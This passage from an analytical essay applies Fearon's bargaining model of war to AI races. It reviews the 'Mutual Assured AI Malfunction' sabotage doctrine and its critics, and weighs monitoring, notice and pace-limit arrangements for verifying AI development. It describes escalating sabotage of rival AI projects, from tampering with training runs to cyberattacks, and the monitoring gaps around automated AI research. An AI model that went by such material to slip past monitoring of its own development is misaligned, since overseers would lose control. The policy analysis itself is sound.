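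A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large the shift must be. A and B share something worth 1 each year, such as influence over a region. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner keeps everything from then on, and the war costs each side c. A values next year's payoffs at δ times this year's. Attacking now is worth a yearly average of p − c to A.

If A waits, its chance of winning falls to p′ next year and stays there. B can try to buy peace by letting A have everything this year. From next year on, the most B would give up to avoid a war is p′ + c, so A attacks if

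p − c > (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + c)

Suppose p is 0.6, c is 0.075 and δ is 0.9. Attacking is then worth 0.525 to A. If B's progress would cut A's chance of winning to 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.275, or about 0.35, so A attacks. If A's chance would fall only to 0.55, waiting is worth about 0.66, so A waits. With these values, A attacks if its chance of winning would fall below about 0.40.

These terms favor peace more than Fearon's do. In his model, B later concedes only what A could get by fighting, p′ − c. Waiting is then worth 0.21 to A after the large fall and 0.5275 after the small one, so even a fall of five percentage points leaves A almost indifferent between peace and war.

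The speed of A's decline matters more than its size. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.2 over eight years, by five percentage points a year. B can then give A enough each year to make waiting worthwhile, even on Fearon's harsher terms. If the same fall happens in one year, B cannot give A enough even by handing over everything. A government that learned only that B would eventually be much stronger would not know which case it was in.

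Better information can therefore start a war as well as prevent one. Under the first set of terms, suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B's research is fast enough to cut A's chance of winning to 0.2, and an 80 percent chance that it would fall only to 0.55. Waiting is worth 0.60 on average, so A waits. If an accurate report then shows that B's research is fast, A attacks. But if A had put the chance of fast research at 50 percent, waiting would have been worth only 0.505, and A would have attacked without any report. An accurate report that B's research was slow could then prevent the war. In this example, A attacks whenever it puts the chance of fast research above about 44 percent.

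Powell describes something similar in Britain before the Second World War. British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became convinced that no acceptable concession would satisfy him, and war became more likely.

The example assumes that each government is a single rational actor, that the stake can be divided in any proportion, that neither side minds risk, and that the shift happens once and both see it coming. It also assumes that war does little damage. With the same fall to 0.2, A would not attack if the damage to each side exceeded about 17 percent of the value of the stake, and a nuclear war would do far more damage than that. The United States and the Soviet Union went through large shifts in relative power without fighting each other directly.

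A limited attack is more tempting, but it may not remove the cause of the fear. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. If A destroyed B's data centers, B would still have its researchers and methods, and A would face the same prospect when B rebuilt. In Iran's case, a second round of attacks followed the first within nine months.

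*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that both of his causes, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The theory would also apply to an AI lead well short of superintelligence if the lead grew quickly and B could use it to extract concessions.

### Deterrence by sabotage

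The worked example leaves out that B has some control over how fast it automates its research, and might go more slowly if it expected A to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this possibility. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI.

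"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that any state that tries to dominate through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with spying and move on to covert tampering with training runs. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centers and power plants, then missile strikes, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

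Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists because large data centers are vulnerable. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, and insiders or hackers could still damage it. They are most concerned about fully autonomous AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

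The threat works only if A can tell which projects to sabotage. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that both sides are likely to get this wrong. A might see B stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. A might also miss a new model design. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. He also worries that each side might attack early because it expects the other to.

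Such errors could be serious. Suppose again that A puts the chance that B's research is in a fast, automated phase at 20 percent. Suppose also that A's intelligence services would raise an alarm in 80 percent of fast cases and, mistakenly, in 20 percent of slow ones. This would be a fairly good record, given how little A can see. Yet half of the alarms would be false, because slow research is four times as likely as fast research before any alarm. If A attacked after every alarm, half of its attacks would hit ordinary research, and it would still miss one fast program in five.

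*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a red line at automated research comes too late. An AI system that writes software well is not far from one that can do AI research, so A would have little time to react after B crossed the line. B could also automate a little more each month without ever taking a step large enough to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that the argument is circular, because A needs B's transparency to enforce the red line but can get it only by threatening to enforce the line. In the war games he had seen, sabotage slowed AI projects without stopping them. He would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which are easier to monitor.

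Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, presents the case that A would have time to notice. Automated research has to expand before it can produce a large lead, and if that takes months or years, foreign intelligence services can follow it. If it took much longer, the rival could copy the advances or steal the models, so the lead might never become decisive. He acknowledges that a large algorithmic breakthrough could cause a sudden jump, though he thinks this would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the state that might sabotage it, and his estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that this dynamic would delay American AI development by six months or more.

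*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to the critics. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time for sabotage. They agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they think it would do so in any race for superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and no rival seems willing to test it.

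They are right that A would fear a hidden advance even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. But an advance lasting "months to years" could be shorter or longer than A's reaction time. If A needs seven months to react, it could stop a two-year advance but not a four-month one. The dispute therefore depends partly on feedback strength (E) and the length of a research cycle, and A has no good measurements of either.

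The threat also affects what B is willing to report. Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to give states leverage to demand inspections, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory to check for hidden missile deployments. But if reporting its true rate of improvement could provoke an attack, B has a strong reason to understate it. A would have to promise not to attack research within agreed limits, and B might doubt that promise for the same reason A doubts B's.

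### Notice, monitoring and limits on pace

States could supplement snapshot declarations with advance notice of important steps, continuous monitoring, and agreed limits on pace. The table applies each to month 24 of Gan's pause, when A would be more than a month too late if it relied on quarterly reports.

| Arrangement | Time A needs (months) | Time A has (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports only | 7.0 | 5.7 | 1.3 months too late |
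| Three months' notice before B resumes research | 4.0 | 8.7 | 4.7 months to spare, if B gives notice |
| Continuous monitoring | 4.0 | 5.7 | 1.7 months to spare, at monitored sites |
| No new chips from the start of the pause | 7.0 | At least 12.0 | At least 5.0 months to spare |

Notice and continuous monitoring both remove the three-month wait for the next report. Notice also warns A before B begins, but it is useless if B advances in secret.

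Notice would still help when nobody is cheating. Outside a pause, B could agree to tell A before letting its models launch large training runs without human approval, or before giving them more than a set share of its research computing. It could also announce a new model when its own researchers started using it, rather than at its public release. If B had announced the national cloud service in Arnold's example, A would have been less likely to misread the new chips. As with military exercises, an unannounced shift would also look more suspicious.

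But A might never see such a shift, because a change in how B uses its chips is much harder to spot than an army on the border. The notice rule would therefore need a way to detect changes that B doesn't announce, such as the spot checks of computing jobs that IFP describes. An honest announcement could also lead A to expect a sudden loss of power and attack before B takes the announced step. A long notice period gives the governments time to negotiate but also gives A time to prepare an attack.

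Continuous monitoring brings news sooner, even if B is cheating, but only at the sites it covers. Its cost largely determines how long Gan's agreement lasts. Gan suggests that a long pause could use a detection standard that tightens over time, requiring inspectors to find a violation within ten months at first and within five months two years later.

More frequent readings produce more false alarms. If one weekly reading in a hundred wrongly suggests that B's research has speeded up, there is a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With monthly readings the chance is 11 percent. False alarms are tolerable if they lead to questions over a hotline or an extra inspection, but not if they lead to sabotage. The two governments would need an agreed way to check an alarm well within the response window.

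Notice and monitoring do not stop B from becoming much stronger very quickly, but a limit on pace could. In the worked example, A can tolerate a large loss of power as long as it happens gradually. The two states might limit how much of its research computing each uses to run its own models, or how many new chips each installs. Both limits apply to inputs, which inspectors can check more easily than a rate of improvement. Such an agreement would go beyond a confidence-building measure because it would restrict what each side may have or do.

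In Gan's model, only chip growth shortens the response window. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would fail at month 10.9. If neither side added chips, B's catch-up time would never fall below 12 months. A could then learn a good deal from a chip count about how long it had to respond, much as other states once could from a count of Iran's centrifuges. But the model assumes that a secret program gets faster only by using more chips or by learning from A. If B could also improve its methods in experiments too small for inspectors to find, the window could shrink while the chip count stayed the same.

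A limit would also have to bind both states. If A stopped alone, B would overtake it after 12 months. Even slowing down alone can increase the overall risk. Gan simulates a rule that slows A's research whenever its monthly risk of catastrophe gets too high. The rule cuts the risk from A's own AI but raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because B continues at full speed and catches up when the technology is most dangerous.

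A mutual limit lasts only if it remains worth keeping for the state that could gain most by leaving it. Gan finds that an agreement lasts longer if both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it. This makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both. In his example, the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. By comparison, the pause in the AI Futures Project's scenario is meant to last five years.
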